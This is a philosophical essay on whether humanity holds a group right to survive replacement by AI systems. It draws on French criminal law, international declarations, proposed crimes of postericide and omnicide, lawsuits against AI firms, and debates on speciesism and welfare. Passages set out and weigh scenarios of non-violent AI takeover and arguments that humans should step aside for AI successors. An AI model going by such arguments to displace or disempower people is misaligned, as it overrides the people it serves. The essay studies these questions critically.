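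Real peoples fit neither definition perfectly. Magyar horsemen brought the Hungarian language to central Europe around 900, but after centuries of intermarriage, only a small part of Hungarians' ancestry comes from them. Most Irish people speak English at home but still regard themselves as the same people as their Irish-speaking ancestors. A people can apparently survive the replacement of its language or most of its ancestry, as long as the change is gradual and each generation grows up among the one before.

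To show why this overlap matters, Frick imagines humans continuing as separate generations, each starting from scratch without knowing that any earlier one existed. The species survives, but Frick thinks much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost.

Outsiders can also join a people. Margalit and Raz say that newcomers do so by slowly changing their tastes and habits, and that belonging depends partly on recognition by other members. Humans who gradually merged with machines would be a similar case. As OpenGlobalRights' *Delinking the “human” from human rights* observes, machines are becoming more like humans and humans more like machines. A woman with a brain implant is still her parents' daughter, and her children might have two implants each. After many generations, their descendants might no longer be *Homo sapiens*, although no generation had broken with its parents.

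AI systems that people build separately are harder to classify. In a non-violent replacement, they would live alongside humans for generations, learn our languages and nurse the last humans. If humanity is like a people, such systems could in principle become members, much as a foreigner can become Hungarian. A defender of the right can rule this out by requiring biological descent, but peoples do not require it so strictly, so doing this weakens the comparison with them.

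Even if some AI systems could join humanity, replacement differs from intermarriage. When a Hungarian marries a Slovak, their children can belong to both families, and neither people has to disappear. In non-violent replacement, humans stop having children. Whether humanity had ended might then depend on whether the last humans thought of the machines caring for them as family or as kind strangers. Their answer would be poor evidence if the machines' makers had designed them to seem like family.

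## Has the law ever treated humanity as something that can be wronged?

In France, a doctor who clones a person commits a "crime against the human species", even if the parents wanted the clone and the child is healthy. The name suggests that humanity is the victim, but a law can protect something without giving it rights. It therefore matters whether a legal text gives humanity a right or only gives people duties to protect it, and whether the text is binding.

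### The human species in criminal law

The French rules began with bioethics laws that parliament passed in 1994. *Article 16-4 of the French Civil Code* opens with "No one may harm the integrity of the human species." It also forbids reproductive cloning, eugenic practices that aim to organise the selection of persons, and genetic changes meant to alter someone's descendants, though it allows research on preventing and treating disease. The *Circulaire du 19 janvier 1995* (1995), official guidance on the laws' criminal provisions, gives the penalty for organised eugenics as twenty years in prison.

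In 2004 the French parliament created a separate category of "crimes against the human species", which covers eugenics and reproductive cloning. The Penal Code lists it right after crimes against humanity. Each crime carries thirty years in prison and a fine of 7.5 million euros, according to the *Présentation sommaire de la loi n° 2004-800 du 6 août 2004* by AP-HP, the public hospitals of Paris. Joining a group that prepares either crime can bring a life sentence, and propaganda for eugenics or cloning is also an offence. A member of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, asked how the government would apply these rules to sects whose doctrine rests on such practices.

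These laws are binding, and the ban on cloning is useful evidence for the argument from peoples. Cloning kills nobody, and the clone would not otherwise have existed, so it is hard to name an individual whom the doctor has made worse off, although some supporters of the ban worry about a child growing up as somebody's copy. Parliament apparently thought that a person could act against the species without harming anyone in particular. But the law only protects the species and does not give it rights, just as laws against forgery protect banknotes without giving them rights.

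The French Penal Code names only two practices as crimes against the human species, and criminal courts may not add a third, even if a lawyer argues that ending the species would harm its "integrity". A successionist in France can publish a book that welcomes AI as humanity's successor, but might be prosecuted for a leaflet promoting reproductive cloning.

In "Protecting the Endangered Human" (2002), the health lawyers George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi proposed a similar worldwide ban. Under their draft treaty, states would make it a crime to start a pregnancy with a cloned embryo, or with one that carries deliberate genetic changes its descendants could inherit. The three feared that such techniques might eventually produce a new, posthuman species. Posthumans might regard ordinary humans as inferior and enslave or kill them, or frightened humans might attack first. The lawyers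 also argued that no scientist or company has the authority to decide for the whole species whether to use these techniques.

A prosecutor under this treaty would have to prove only that the accused meant to carry out the procedure, not that they meant to end humanity. That makes the crime easier to prove but also very broad. It would cover a couple who corrected a gene for cystic fibrosis in their embryo, which would hardly create a new species. The treaty would not cover replacement by AI, which involves no embryos, but the argument about authority also applies to AI. That argument resembles Arendt's objection to anyone deciding who may inhabit the earth.

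States have not adopted the treaty. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, and a court in Shenzhen later sent him to prison for three years for practising medicine illegally.

### Declarations about humankind

UNESCO's *Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations* (1997) contains the plainest official statement that humanity should continue. Under Article 3, people now alive should strive for the "maintenance and perpetuation of humankind" while respecting human dignity. Article 6 adds that scientific and technological progress should not impair the preservation of the human species.

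Unlike the French laws, Article 3 seems to apply to non-violent replacement. A generation that contentedly let humanity end would not be striving to perpetuate it. Respect for human dignity would still rule out forcing anyone to have children, so a government could offer parents money and housing but could not ban contraception. But the declaration isn't binding and gives humanity no rights. Experts meeting in Tenerife in 1994 drafted a declaration of the rights of future generations, but the text that UNESCO's member states adopted in 1997 concerns the responsibilities of present generations.

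France tried to go further in 2015, when it presented a draft Universal Declaration of Humankind Rights at the Paris climate conference. Corinne Lepage, a former environment minister, had led the drafting and delivered the text to President François Hollande in her report *Déclaration universelle des droits de l’humanité* (2015). The draft makes humanity itself the holder of six rights:

1. a healthy environment;
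2. development;
3. protection of its common heritage;
4. common goods such as air and water;
5. peace;
6. freedom to determine its fate.

The draft lists no right to go on existing, and mentions the continuity of human existence only as one of four guiding principles. Humanity's freedom to determine its fate resembles a people's right to self-determination, so putting AI permanently in charge would violate it more clearly than a voluntary end to births would. The draft would also give present generations a duty to guide scientific and technical progress towards the preservation of humankind and other species.

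According to Verfassungsblog's *The Universal Declaration of the Rights of Humankind*, the draft's right-holder, humankind, includes past, present and future generations, and organisations as well as individuals. Read literally, this definition would make the companies building AI part of humanity. Including other generations fits the corporate conception better than the collective one, because living people would then be only a small part of the right-holder and could not waive its rights by themselves.

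Le Bris, who helped draft the declaration, explains in *The legal implications of the Draft Universal Declaration* that the drafters intended it as soft law, which does not bind states but may influence later treaties and customs. Hollande sent it to the UN Secretary-General in April 2016, but the General Assembly has not adopted it. Le Bris also quotes a critic, Philippe Weckel, who asks what rights held by an abstract entity would be worth beside the rights of persons.

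Humanity does hold rights under one binding treaty, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982). As Le Bris points out, Article 137 vests all rights in the resources of the deep seabed in "mankind as a whole". The International Seabed Authority acts on mankind's behalf. Humanity therefore has a legal representative for this one purpose and a claim to manganese and nickel on the ocean floor, but no comparable claim to its own survival. The treaty shows that states can make humanity a legal right-holder. It is weak evidence that humanity has moral standing, since states can also give legal rights to a bank or a port authority.

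In 2023, experts led by the South African lawyer Sandy Liebenberg drew up the *Maastricht Principles on The Human Rights of Future Generations*. The Principles present much of their content as existing international law, but states have not adopted them. Under Principle 17, a state violates future generations' rights if it develops or uses AI systems that threaten the full enjoyment of those rights. Principle 9 puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead with a dangerous activity, so a laboratory could not defend itself by pointing out that nobody had proved its systems dangerous. The burden grows with the scale and irreversibility of the threat.

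The Principles give these rights to future persons, groups and peoples, defined as those who do not yet exist "but will exist". States adopted the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* in 2024, and a draft of it similarly defines future generations as those who will inherit the planet. If humanity ends, the generations that would have followed never exist, so under the Principles' definition they have no rights to violate. A company could therefore wrong our great-grandchildren by leaving them poisoned rivers, but not by preventing them from ever existing.

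The drafters had a good reason for this definition. Under Principle 4, nobody has an obligation to give birth, and a right of possible people to come into existence would threaten that freedom. But the definition also means that the rights of future generations cannot substitute for a right held by humanity.

### One state's survival and everyone's

International judges have had to consider humanity's survival mainly because of nuclear weapons. In 1996 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on whether international law ever permits a state to threaten or use them. The Court accepted that nuclear weapons could destroy all civilisation and the planet's entire ecosystem. It found that using them would generally break the law of armed conflict, but it could not decide whether this also applied in an extreme case of self-defence, when "the very survival of a State" was at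 stake. The judges split seven to seven on this part, and the president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, cast the deciding vote.

In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice referred to every state's fundamental right to survival. It named no competing right of humanity, and treated the danger to everyone as a fact about the weapons. Judge Bedjaoui wrote separately that it would be foolhardy to put a state's survival above the survival of mankind. Judge Shahabuddeen dissented, doubting that international law could allow one state to take a step that might destroy mankind, and with it every other state.

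Their position seems stronger. A state exists for its people, and a war that killed everyone would not save them. But the opinion is still the best evidence of how the law ranks a state's survival against humanity's, and it gives humanity no clear priority. A government that believed it needed a dangerous AI system to survive against a rival could make much the same argument the Court left open for nuclear weapons.

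The Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further in its 2025 advisory opinion on the climate emergency, which Chile and Colombia had requested. It recognised a right to a healthy climate. Individuals hold this right, but it also protects the collective interest of present and future generations in a climate fit to live in. The judges also held, by four votes to three, that states may never permit conduct that could irreversibly damage the ecosystem on which life depends, whatever their treaties say. By the same margin, they endorsed treating nature as a subject of rights.

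This collective right is closer to a right of humanity than anything in the 1996 opinion. Advisory opinions do not bind states as judgments do, although the Court expects the members of its human-rights system to follow its reasoning. The right also protects only the climate, so it might not prohibit AI systems from gently replacing humanity if they looked after the forests and left the ecosystem in better condition.

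### Postericide and omnicide

In *Endangering Humanity* (2017), the political theorist Catriona McKinnon proposes an international crime of "postericide", which she defines as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity".

For McKinnon, humanity is near extinction when an "extinction mechanism" is at work, meaning a process fit to reduce the world's population quickly or kill everyone within a short time. Conduct is postericidal if it creates such a mechanism or makes an existing one worse. Numbers and time alone do not determine whether humanity is near extinction. There may once have been as few as 2,000 to 5,000 humans, whose existence was precarious for a long period without extinction being imminent. In the future, a benign AI might help a tiny population to reproduce so reliably that its size did not matter.

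In one of McKinnon's examples, the world has warmed by four degrees, and a multinational company cools it by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere while greenhouse gases keep building up. Fifty years later, a financial crash destroys the company, the spraying stops, and temperatures quickly rise to seven degrees or more above their old level. People took this risk, though nobody wanted the outcome.

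McKinnon bases the crime on damage to human security. She does not base it on the badness of extinction itself, because she doubts that international criminal law exists to protect such things as the progress of knowledge or the value of the species for its own sake. Human security means being safe from threats such as violence, hunger and disease, and being able to rely on staying safe. Someone who is unharmed today but expects an attack next week is not secure. An extinction mechanism would take this assurance away from everyone alive, and from people born while it was operating.

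Existing international crimes, such as genocide, require intention. Postericide would also cover recklessness, which means knowingly exposing other people to an impermissible risk. The head of an AI laboratory who carries on despite expecting human extinction could therefore commit postericide without wanting that result. McKinnon wants prosecutors to be able to bring charges before a catastrophe happens, just as police can charge a drunk driver who has not hit anyone.

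It is less clear how courts would decide which risks are serious enough. McKinnon borrows a test from the philosopher Henry Shue, who thinks we may ignore exact probabilities under three conditions:

1. The possible loss is massive.
2. People understand well how it would happen, and the conditions for it are building up.
3. Preventing it would not cost too much.

Condition 2 is a problem in the case of AI. McKinnon herself lists AI among the dangers for which there is much less evidence and reliable theory than for climate change. A defence lawyer could argue that nobody understands how AI would cause extinction well enough for the test to apply.

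McKinnon also imagines a case close to non-violent replacement. In it, the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, a real group, persuades most people to stop having children. Within a century, humanity survives only through a few pockets of people who still have them. If each person's right to security imposed duties on every other individual, those who stopped would have a duty to become parents. They would owe that duty partly to themselves, because their own security would suffer too. McKinnon rejects both conclusions. She prefers to treat security as a public good, which protects people by reducing threats in general.

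So childless couples would not commit postericide. A company whose AI companions led millions of people to give up on having families is a harder case. McKinnon's account would give a reason to punish the company only if the last humans' security suffered, for example because its products left old people without enough carers or food.

Humanity might not be the victim of this crime. Larry May has argued that international crimes can harm humanity as a group, much as attacks on a club's members harm the club. But he generally limits this to attacks on people for belonging to some smaller group, so endangering everyone equally would not count. McKinnon would drop the idea of harm to humanity altogether. She sides with Andrew Altman and Christopher Wellman, who hold that the Nazis harmed the humanity of their Jewish victims but did not harm "humanity itself". On this view, the victims of postericide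 are individual people, though in McKinnon's theory wrongdoers still have to answer to humanity as a community.

McKinnon admits that the law might make the danger worse, because powerful people could respond by hiding what they were doing.

Omnicide is a narrower crime. *International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* defines it as the intentional destruction of humanity and argues that it is not a special case of genocide or of crimes against humanity. Humanity is not among the groups that the Genocide Convention protects, and the statute of the International Criminal Court limits crimes against humanity to attacks on civilians that further the policy of a state or organisation. A lone biologist who released an engineered virus would not be furthering such a policy. The paper addresses such cases because new technologies could allow many states and smaller actors to cause extinction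 on their own.

Omnicide requires intent, so the reckless head of a laboratory would not be guilty of it. A government that secretly sterilised everyone to make room for AI presumably would be, even if people lived out their lives in comfort. A successionist engineer who builds attractive AI companions in the hope that people will stop having children is a harder case. The engineer intends humanity to end, but it would end through other people's free choices, and it is doubtful whether this counts as destroying anything.

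Either proposal would need a treaty. States are already negotiating one on crimes against humanity, which could be ready as soon as 2029, according to Human Rights Watch's *Recommendations for the International Convention on Prevention and Punishment* (2025). But the draft they are working from concerns attacks on civilian populations, not threats to the species.

### Who could go to court

Even a well-defined right is of little practical use if nobody can enforce it. In international law, the most likely claimant would be a state. The International Court of Justice said in 1970 that states owe some duties to the international community as a whole, such as the duty not to commit genocide, and that every state has a legal interest in them. The Gambia used a similar principle to sue Myanmar. In its 2025 climate opinion, the Court said that states also owe the international community a duty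 to prevent significant harm to the climate. No court has recognised a similar duty not to replace humanity.

The Marshall Islands, where the United States once tested nuclear weapons, tried something similar in 2014 by bringing cases against nine nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate disarmament in good faith. Only India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom had accepted the Court's general jurisdiction, so the other six cases did not proceed. In 2016 the Court dismissed the remaining three because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. The president's casting vote decided the British case. A small state that sued on humanity's behalf over AI could meet the same obstacles, and it could not sue a company at the Court.

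Guardians could speak for people who are not yet born. The *Maastricht Principles on The Human Rights of Future Generations* recommend ombudspersons, trustees and reserved seats in parliaments. In 1993 the Supreme Court of the Philippines let a group of children challenge logging licences on behalf of future generations. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review public bodies' decisions and make recommendations but cannot overturn those decisions.

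A guardian for future generations could object if a government wanted to hand permanent power to AI. But if AI replaced humanity without violence, the guardian would have nobody left to represent once the last child had been born.

Litigants in the United States have relied on ordinary domestic law. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies themselves see a high risk of extreme devastation, including "the deaths of literally every human being on the planet". According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits want a court order barring further development of products such as ChatGPT, Gemini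 and Claude.

The legal basis is much narrower than the language about extinction suggests. The nonprofits rely on a California statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, which people more often use against misleading advertising. They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful: letting AI systems improve themselves, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers or that can escape their developers' control. No court had ruled on these claims when the site published its report the next day.

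None of this requires humanity to have a right, and the nonprofits don't sue as humanity's representatives. Under the statute, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property themselves. The California Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement if it spends resources responding to a practice that threatens its existing mission. The resources a nonprofit spends campaigning against the danger might therefore be enough, though a fear that everyone will die would not be enough by itself.

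The complaint describes violent dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. But an order against developing superintelligence would also stop companies from building peaceful successors to humanity. The suit could therefore protect humanity from replacement even if no judge decided whether replacement would wrong humanity.

Other plaintiffs want AI to move faster. In September 2026, an antitrust suit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google of illegally agreeing to slow down, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The suit is about harm to paying subscribers. Courts are used to customers who say they got less than they paid for, so this complaint is more familiar to them than an objection to the end of humanity.

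Three days after the nonprofits filed their case, California sued OpenAI under the same statute and the law of public nuisance. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the plaintiff is "the People of the State of California". About 39 million people can appear in court as a single party because they elect an official with the power to sue for them. Nobody has a similar power to sue for humanity, except in seabed mining.

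## Does the argument from group survival escape the charge of prejudice?

Anyone who spoke for humanity, in court or elsewhere, would face Page's accusation that favouring humans is a prejudice. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, suggests testing arguments for keeping humans in control of the future by replacing "human values" with "North American values" and seeing whether they now seem to favour an arbitrary group. For example, many people say that the universe would be worse if beings without human values ran it, but few would say the same about people without North American values.

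### Barnett's charge

Barnett mainly criticises a common argument for slowing AI down, that extinction would destroy so much future value that even a small reduction in the risk justifies a long delay. He accepts this reasoning for an asteroid that would leave no complex life, but not for an AI takeover, after which civilisation could continue. He argues that people who consider a takeover as great a loss as the asteroid must care about the human species as a category. He compares an AI takeover to each generation dying and leaving the world to people who did not exist before. Critics reply that nobody knows whether AI lives would have any value, and Barnett answers that AI lives might equally have more value than ours.

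Barnett calls human extinction a devastating tragedy for the people alive at the time, and he does not want AI to replace anyone by force. But he objects to putting the species ahead of its living members, some of whom may die of diseases that faster progress in AI would have cured.

The argument from peoples avoids part of this charge, because it does not claim that the future would be worthless without humans. But it treats a group's survival as morally important, so it should have to pass Barnett's test too. Barnett did not apply the test to claims about survival, but it gives different results for different claims.

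| Claim about humanity | Same claim about North Americans | Does the second sound prejudiced? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody may kill humans or forcibly stop them having children. | Nobody may kill North Americans or forcibly stop them having children. | No |
| Humans may govern their own affairs. | North Americans may govern their own affairs. | No |
| Humans must always rule over every other kind of mind. | North Americans must always rule over everyone else. | Yes |
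| AI systems must not become numerous, even if they harm nobody. | Foreigners must not become numerous, even if they harm nobody. | Yes |

### Survival as an excuse for exclusion

The last row is close to an argument that has led to murder. In *Le Grand Remplacement* (2011), the French writer Renaud Camus claimed that elites were deliberately replacing white Europeans with immigrants, especially Muslims. There is no such plot, and the theory treats even the French-born grandchildren of immigrants as foreigners. In March 2019, a gunman who had called his manifesto "The Great Replacement" murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's report *The Great Replacement* (2019) found that such ideas had spread across social media and into the language of mainstream politicians.

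The comparison with peoples seemed attractive because it ranks no group above another, but the Christchurch manifesto shows that this is not enough to escape the charge of prejudice. As Moses explains in *"White Genocide" and the Ethics of Public Analysis* (2019), the killer denied that Europeans were superior, claimed to bear no ill will towards any culture, and listed "ethnic autonomy" among his slogans. He said he was preventing a genocide of white people. But he assumed that Europeans should be supreme in Europe and in the countries they had settled. Those countries include New Zealand, where British settlers had taken most of the land from the Māori.

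Some opponents of immigration also invoke group rights without calling for violence. According to spiked's *Talk of a 'white genocide' is morally grotesque* (2026), the British commentator Carl Benjamin asked why the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples should not apply to the English. The English are a people, and nobody may destroy or forcibly assimilate them. But states adopted the declaration mainly for peoples who had lost land and power to colonisers, whereas the English have kept their language, schools and courts. The declaration also doesn't give any people a right to have neighbours of the same ancestry.

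### Existing is not the same as dominating

*Should The Future Be Human?* asks whether it was racist for Native Americans to oppose English colonists who would wipe them out. It obviously wasn't, and the essay's explanation is that everyone has basic rights to life, liberty and property. The same rights would justify resisting AI systems that attacked us, however advanced they were. But the essay is more willing to accept replacement by AI that uses no force, so this defense against the charge of prejudice does little for someone who objects to that kind of replacement too.

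A right to exist is also much narrower than a right to stay dominant or unmixed. From 1901 Australia kept out most non-European immigrants, partly through a dictation test that officials could give in any European language they chose. Supporters said the policy protected the nation. The government abolished what was left of it in 1973. The nation still exists, although it has changed and about three in ten people living there today were born abroad.

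Changes in population can still wrong a people. After the Soviet Union annexed Latvia in 1940, it deported tens of thousands of people and later brought in workers from other Soviet republics. Partly as a result, the Latvian share of the population fell from about three-quarters in 1935 to 52 per cent in 1989. Latvians had good reason to complain about a foreign government making these decisions for them, but the Russian children born in Latvia had done them no wrong.

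If a few companies filled the world with AI systems without asking anyone, humans could make the same complaint as the Latvians. But someone who objects only to the number of artificial minds, or to their holding good jobs, sounds more like a supporter of the White Australia policy.

The comparison with peoples supports a weaker claim than many defenders of humanity want. A few million humans with enough land and income to raise families would still exist as a group, even if AI systems vastly outnumbered them. Self-determination would let them run their own affairs, but not everyone else's. Barnett is right that a claim to rule the whole future simply because we are human looks like prejudice.

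### A right for every group

Every people has the same right to exist, and Newman's mutuality principle requires each to consider outsiders' well-being when it uses that right. The Christchurch killer violated this principle because he denied Muslims the safety he demanded for Europeans.

But a rule can treat all groups equally and still be cruel to individuals. Writers of the French New Right, such as Alain de Benoist, have defended every people's right to preserve its difference. Some far-right activists conclude that each people should live in its own homeland. This rule treats the French and the Algerians alike, but it could force a woman born in Lyon to Algerian parents to leave her home for a country where she has never lived. A group's right to exist therefore must not override individual rights, including those of people who belong to more than one group or to none.

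Humanity's defenders also have to explain why other species lack the same right. Hunters killed the last known pair of great auks in Iceland in 1844, and hardly anyone thinks they violated a right held by the species. Under Raz's theory, the explanation can rest on the auks' interests rather than their species. A great auk had an interest in staying alive and perhaps in raising its chick, but presumably not in whether there would be great auks in a thousand years. Many humans do care whether there will be humans then. A defender who relies on this difference would have to apply the same test to AI systems.

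### Loyalty without superiority

Finneron-Burns borrows the distinction between what matters to the universe and what matters to us from Bernard Williams, who tried to defend loyalty to humans without claiming that they are superior. In "The Human Prejudice", he argued that being human can itself be a reason for special consideration (Grau, *A Sensible Speciesism?*, 2016). His opponents think that a property such as rationality or sentience should count instead, whoever has it. Williams asked why those properties should count. If they count because they matter to us, being human can count for the same reason, since it matters to us too.

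Williams then imagined that aliens wiser and better than us arrive and conclude that the universe would be better without us. He doubted that his opponents could justify resisting. In a milder version, the aliens painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Williams compared human resistance to an ethnic or cultural group defending its identity against another group that wants to dominate or assimilate it. The comparison between humanity and peoples therefore has a precedent, although Williams used it to explain loyalty, not to derive a group right. He was also aware of the lies and violence that often accompany such loyalties.

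Peter Singer replied that the courageous thing is to side with whoever is right and ignore "tribal instincts". He thought it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would ever find that removing our species was the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery. But if it really were the only way, he said, we should accept it.

Julian Savulescu objected that species membership is arbitrary, since it depends on traits like the ability to interbreed. Grau answers that Williams meant the everyday idea of a human being, not the biologist's. If we discovered that half the people we know were made of silicon, we would probably still regard them as human. This makes Williams's loyalty to humans less arbitrary, but also less reliable as a defence against replacement, because people who grew up with artificial friends might come to regard them as human too.

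Savulescu also argued that racists could treat race as a basic reason, just as humanists treat being human. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes work in practice, and that racists usually leave their discrimination unexplained or justify it with false claims, for instance about intelligence. That may be true, but the Christchurch killer denied that his race was superior, so racists do not always differ from humanists in this way. Williams shows that loyalty to humans need not rest on a false belief about their importance, but he does not show what people may do out of that loyalty.

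Nina Panickssery's *Why I am not a successionist* compares loyalty to humanity with loyalty to family. Panickssery would not kill or sterilise her relatives so that smarter, kinder people could take their place, and she opposes replacing humanity for the same reason. She concedes that a definition of moral value that required biological humans would be hard to justify. She does not object to very gradual change in which each generation comes from the last and endorses the next, so Barnett's comparison with ordinary generations would not persuade her. In her example of replacement by non-descendants, chimpanzees raise llamas for meat until the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over.

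Panickssery says that biology has hardwired this preference for her own kind. One commenter replied that he also had a hardwired preference, for hurting his opponents, and worked hard to suppress it. A preference also isn't a reason for someone who doesn't share it, and Page could answer that he prefers digital minds.

Panickssery sees this problem. In a comment, she says it would be odd to tell other people to prefer her family to their own, but that people can agree on a right to prefer their own families. A group right is similar in that it gives other people a duty without requiring them to share the preference. Strangers must not take your children away, even though they don't have to love them. Likewise, Page would have a duty not to stop other people from continuing humanity, even if he didn't prefer humans himself.

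Since a group right binds outsiders, it needs a justification that outsiders can accept. Billions of living people have an interest in having people live after them, which is a better basis for the right than "They are my kind," which is not enough. Singer's fair judge would have to count that interest, whatever species had it. This argument depends less on partiality than Williams's does, so it is less open to the charge of speciesism. But a fair judge would also count the interests of anyone who stood to lose from humanity's survival.

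### How far may a threatened group go?

People who believe their group is about to disappear may think this permits almost anything. Moses observes that perpetrators of genocide invariably see themselves as acting in self-defence. The Christchurch killer justified killing even children on the grounds that they would grow up.

The best-known philosophical defence of an exception for survival is Michael Walzer's doctrine of "supreme emergency", from *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). It allows a community to attack civilians deliberately if this is its only hope of preventing an imminent moral catastrophe. *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster* (Primoratz, 2011) describes Walzer's main example, the British bombing of German cities during the Second World War. Walzer thought the early raids were a crime but still justified, because Britain seemed to be the last obstacle to Nazi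 rule over most of Europe. He did not defend most of the later bombing, which came after it was clear that Germany would not win.

Walzer hesitantly extended the exception to a single people facing extermination or enslavement. He later wrote that when a community's "ongoingness" is threatened, the only greater loss we can imagine is "the destruction of humanity itself". Someone might conclude that it is permissible to go even further to prevent AI from replacing humanity, for example by bombing a city to destroy its data centres.

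Walzer's critics give good reasons to resist this conclusion. C. A. J. Coady asks why states should have this exemption but not rebel groups, or even corporations and individuals in desperate trouble. He concludes that nobody should have it. Stephen Nathanson worries that people are too quick to see emergencies. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans felt that their civilisation was in danger, and supporters of the attackers probably felt the same about theirs. Brian Orend thinks that killing civilians in such an emergency is always wrong, but may be excusable, like grabbing a bystander as a shield out of mortal terror. Primoratz replies that leaders usually make these decisions in committees, with time to think.

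Benbaji, in *Dehumanization, Lesser Evil and the Supreme Emergency Exemption*, imagines a small, decent community that can avoid extermination only by using weapons of mass destruction. On the usual reading of Walzer's supreme emergency doctrine, its leaders may use them even if they kill more innocent people than they save. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, defends the doctrine as tightly limited. Reiner (2015), in *'Supreme Emergencies', Ontological Holism, and Rights to Communal Membership*, argues that Walzer values communities only because they matter to their members. If so, Benbaji's example is still troubling, because the innocent people on the other side also have lives and communities that matter to them.

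Primoratz proposes a stricter exception that covers only the extermination of a people or its expulsion from its land. A threat to a state's independence would not qualify. By the same standard, a plan to put AI permanently in charge would not justify killing civilians, even though it would end human self-determination.

Non-violent replacement would not qualify either. It would not exterminate or expel anyone, and people would have decades to change course by having children or voting for different policies. Killing people to prevent it would save no existing lives. An AI system about to kill everyone would be a real emergency, but Nathanson's warning would still apply, because people can sincerely but wrongly believe that a laboratory is about to end humanity.

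### Two defenders of humanity

Suppose someone campaigns against AI replacing humanity. She wants families to keep the means to raise children, and she wants the public, rather than a few companies, to decide how far AI systems take over. She would support the same protections for any other group whose members cared about its future. She counts people with brain implants as human, and she campaigns through elections and lawsuits. Her argument may fail for other reasons, but it is not speciesist, because it gives no one's interests extra weight for being human.

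The other campaigner says that machines must serve humans for ever, whatever the machines turn out to be like. He calls AI nurses invaders and people with implants traitors, and thinks that engineers are fair targets. Barnett's test shows that he is asking for supremacy and purity, even if he borrows the language of peoples' rights.

The charge is harder to assess when someone objects to non-violent replacement even if nobody alive wants humanity to continue. This person can't appeal to the wishes of the living, so they must value humanity itself, as Frick does. They can do this without being speciesist, just as you can want an old language to survive without thinking that its speakers' pain matters more than other people's. It becomes speciesism if they would let other beings suffer for humanity's sake but would not let humans suffer as much for another group's sake.

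## How would humanity's claim weigh against the claims of AI successors?

If AI systems can fare well or badly, a fair judge of humanity's claim would have to count their interests too. Nobody knows yet whether they can. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey of 67 people with relevant expertise. Their median estimates were a 90 per cent chance that "digital minds", meaning computer systems with subjective experience, are possible and a 50 per cent chance that somebody will have created them by 2050, though the sample probably included too many people who already took the idea seriously. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a more political test, which would suit people who think ethics exists to help us live together. Under this test, we should provisionally treat a new kind of entity as having well-being if its goals conflict with ours and political institutions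 could ease the conflict.

To compare the claims, we can assume for the sake of argument that AI successors have well-being, possibly much more of it than humans.

### The case for stepping aside

The philosopher Derek Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* that once we can design artificial creatures that live much better lives than we do and use resources more efficiently, we should engineer our own extinction to make room for them. He assumes we will be able to build minds like ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, and that we could leave out vices such as cruelty.

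The argument starts from cases like climate change. It would be wrong to keep heating the planet for a modest gain to ourselves, even though the people who suffered would not have been born under a different policy. Shiller sees no good way to forbid harming the future like this without also asking us to benefit it when we would give up comparatively little. Replacing ourselves would benefit it greatly, because the land and energy that now support human lives could support better ones. He compares this to Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should choose whichever of their possible children is likely to have the best life.

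Shiller's proposal is very close to non-violent replacement. He rules out force and suicide, and suggests that each human generation could be smaller than the last. The last humans would have their "artificial progeny" for company. He claims that this would be the good and decent thing to do, not that we are obliged to do it, and he allows that people may have a right to natural children. He also accepts that sceptics may read the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

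If Scheffler is right that much of what we value depends on other people living after us, the last human generations could lose a lot by being replaced, at least if their AI successors could not carry on what those generations cared about.

We can also distinguish harming future beings from failing to benefit them. A girl who grows up beside a poisoned river has a complaint, even if she would never have been born under a cleaner policy, but an artificial mind that nobody builds has none. Shiller replies that nearly every policy with distant effects brings both benefits and harms. If the harms always took priority, we could hardly do anything, so benefits to future beings must carry some weight. That seems correct, but those benefits can carry some weight without being enough to override a right.

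Shiller also considers the objection that humans, like pandas, add to the world's diversity. He answers that designers could make artificial creatures far more varied than humans, and that if the species itself has value, a token number of people in small communities would be enough to preserve it. This is a good answer to someone who values the species as a conservationist might, but it would not satisfy people outside those communities who wanted grandchildren.

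### Why theories of welfare tend to favour replacement

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a creature that gains far more from whatever it consumes than others lose by giving it up. Utilitarians, who want as much total well-being as possible, would apparently have to give it everything, including our lives. Nozick meant this as an objection to utilitarianism.

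Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that computers could make the utility monster real, though they call it a "super-beneficiary" because "monster" might be offensive. A digital mind might run thousands of times faster than a brain, and so have thousands of years of experience in one calendar year. It might also cost much less to keep alive than a human body. Evolution gave us pains more intense than our pleasures, because an animal can lose everything in a few seconds of fire but gain much less from one meal. A designer of digital minds would not have to copy this imbalance.

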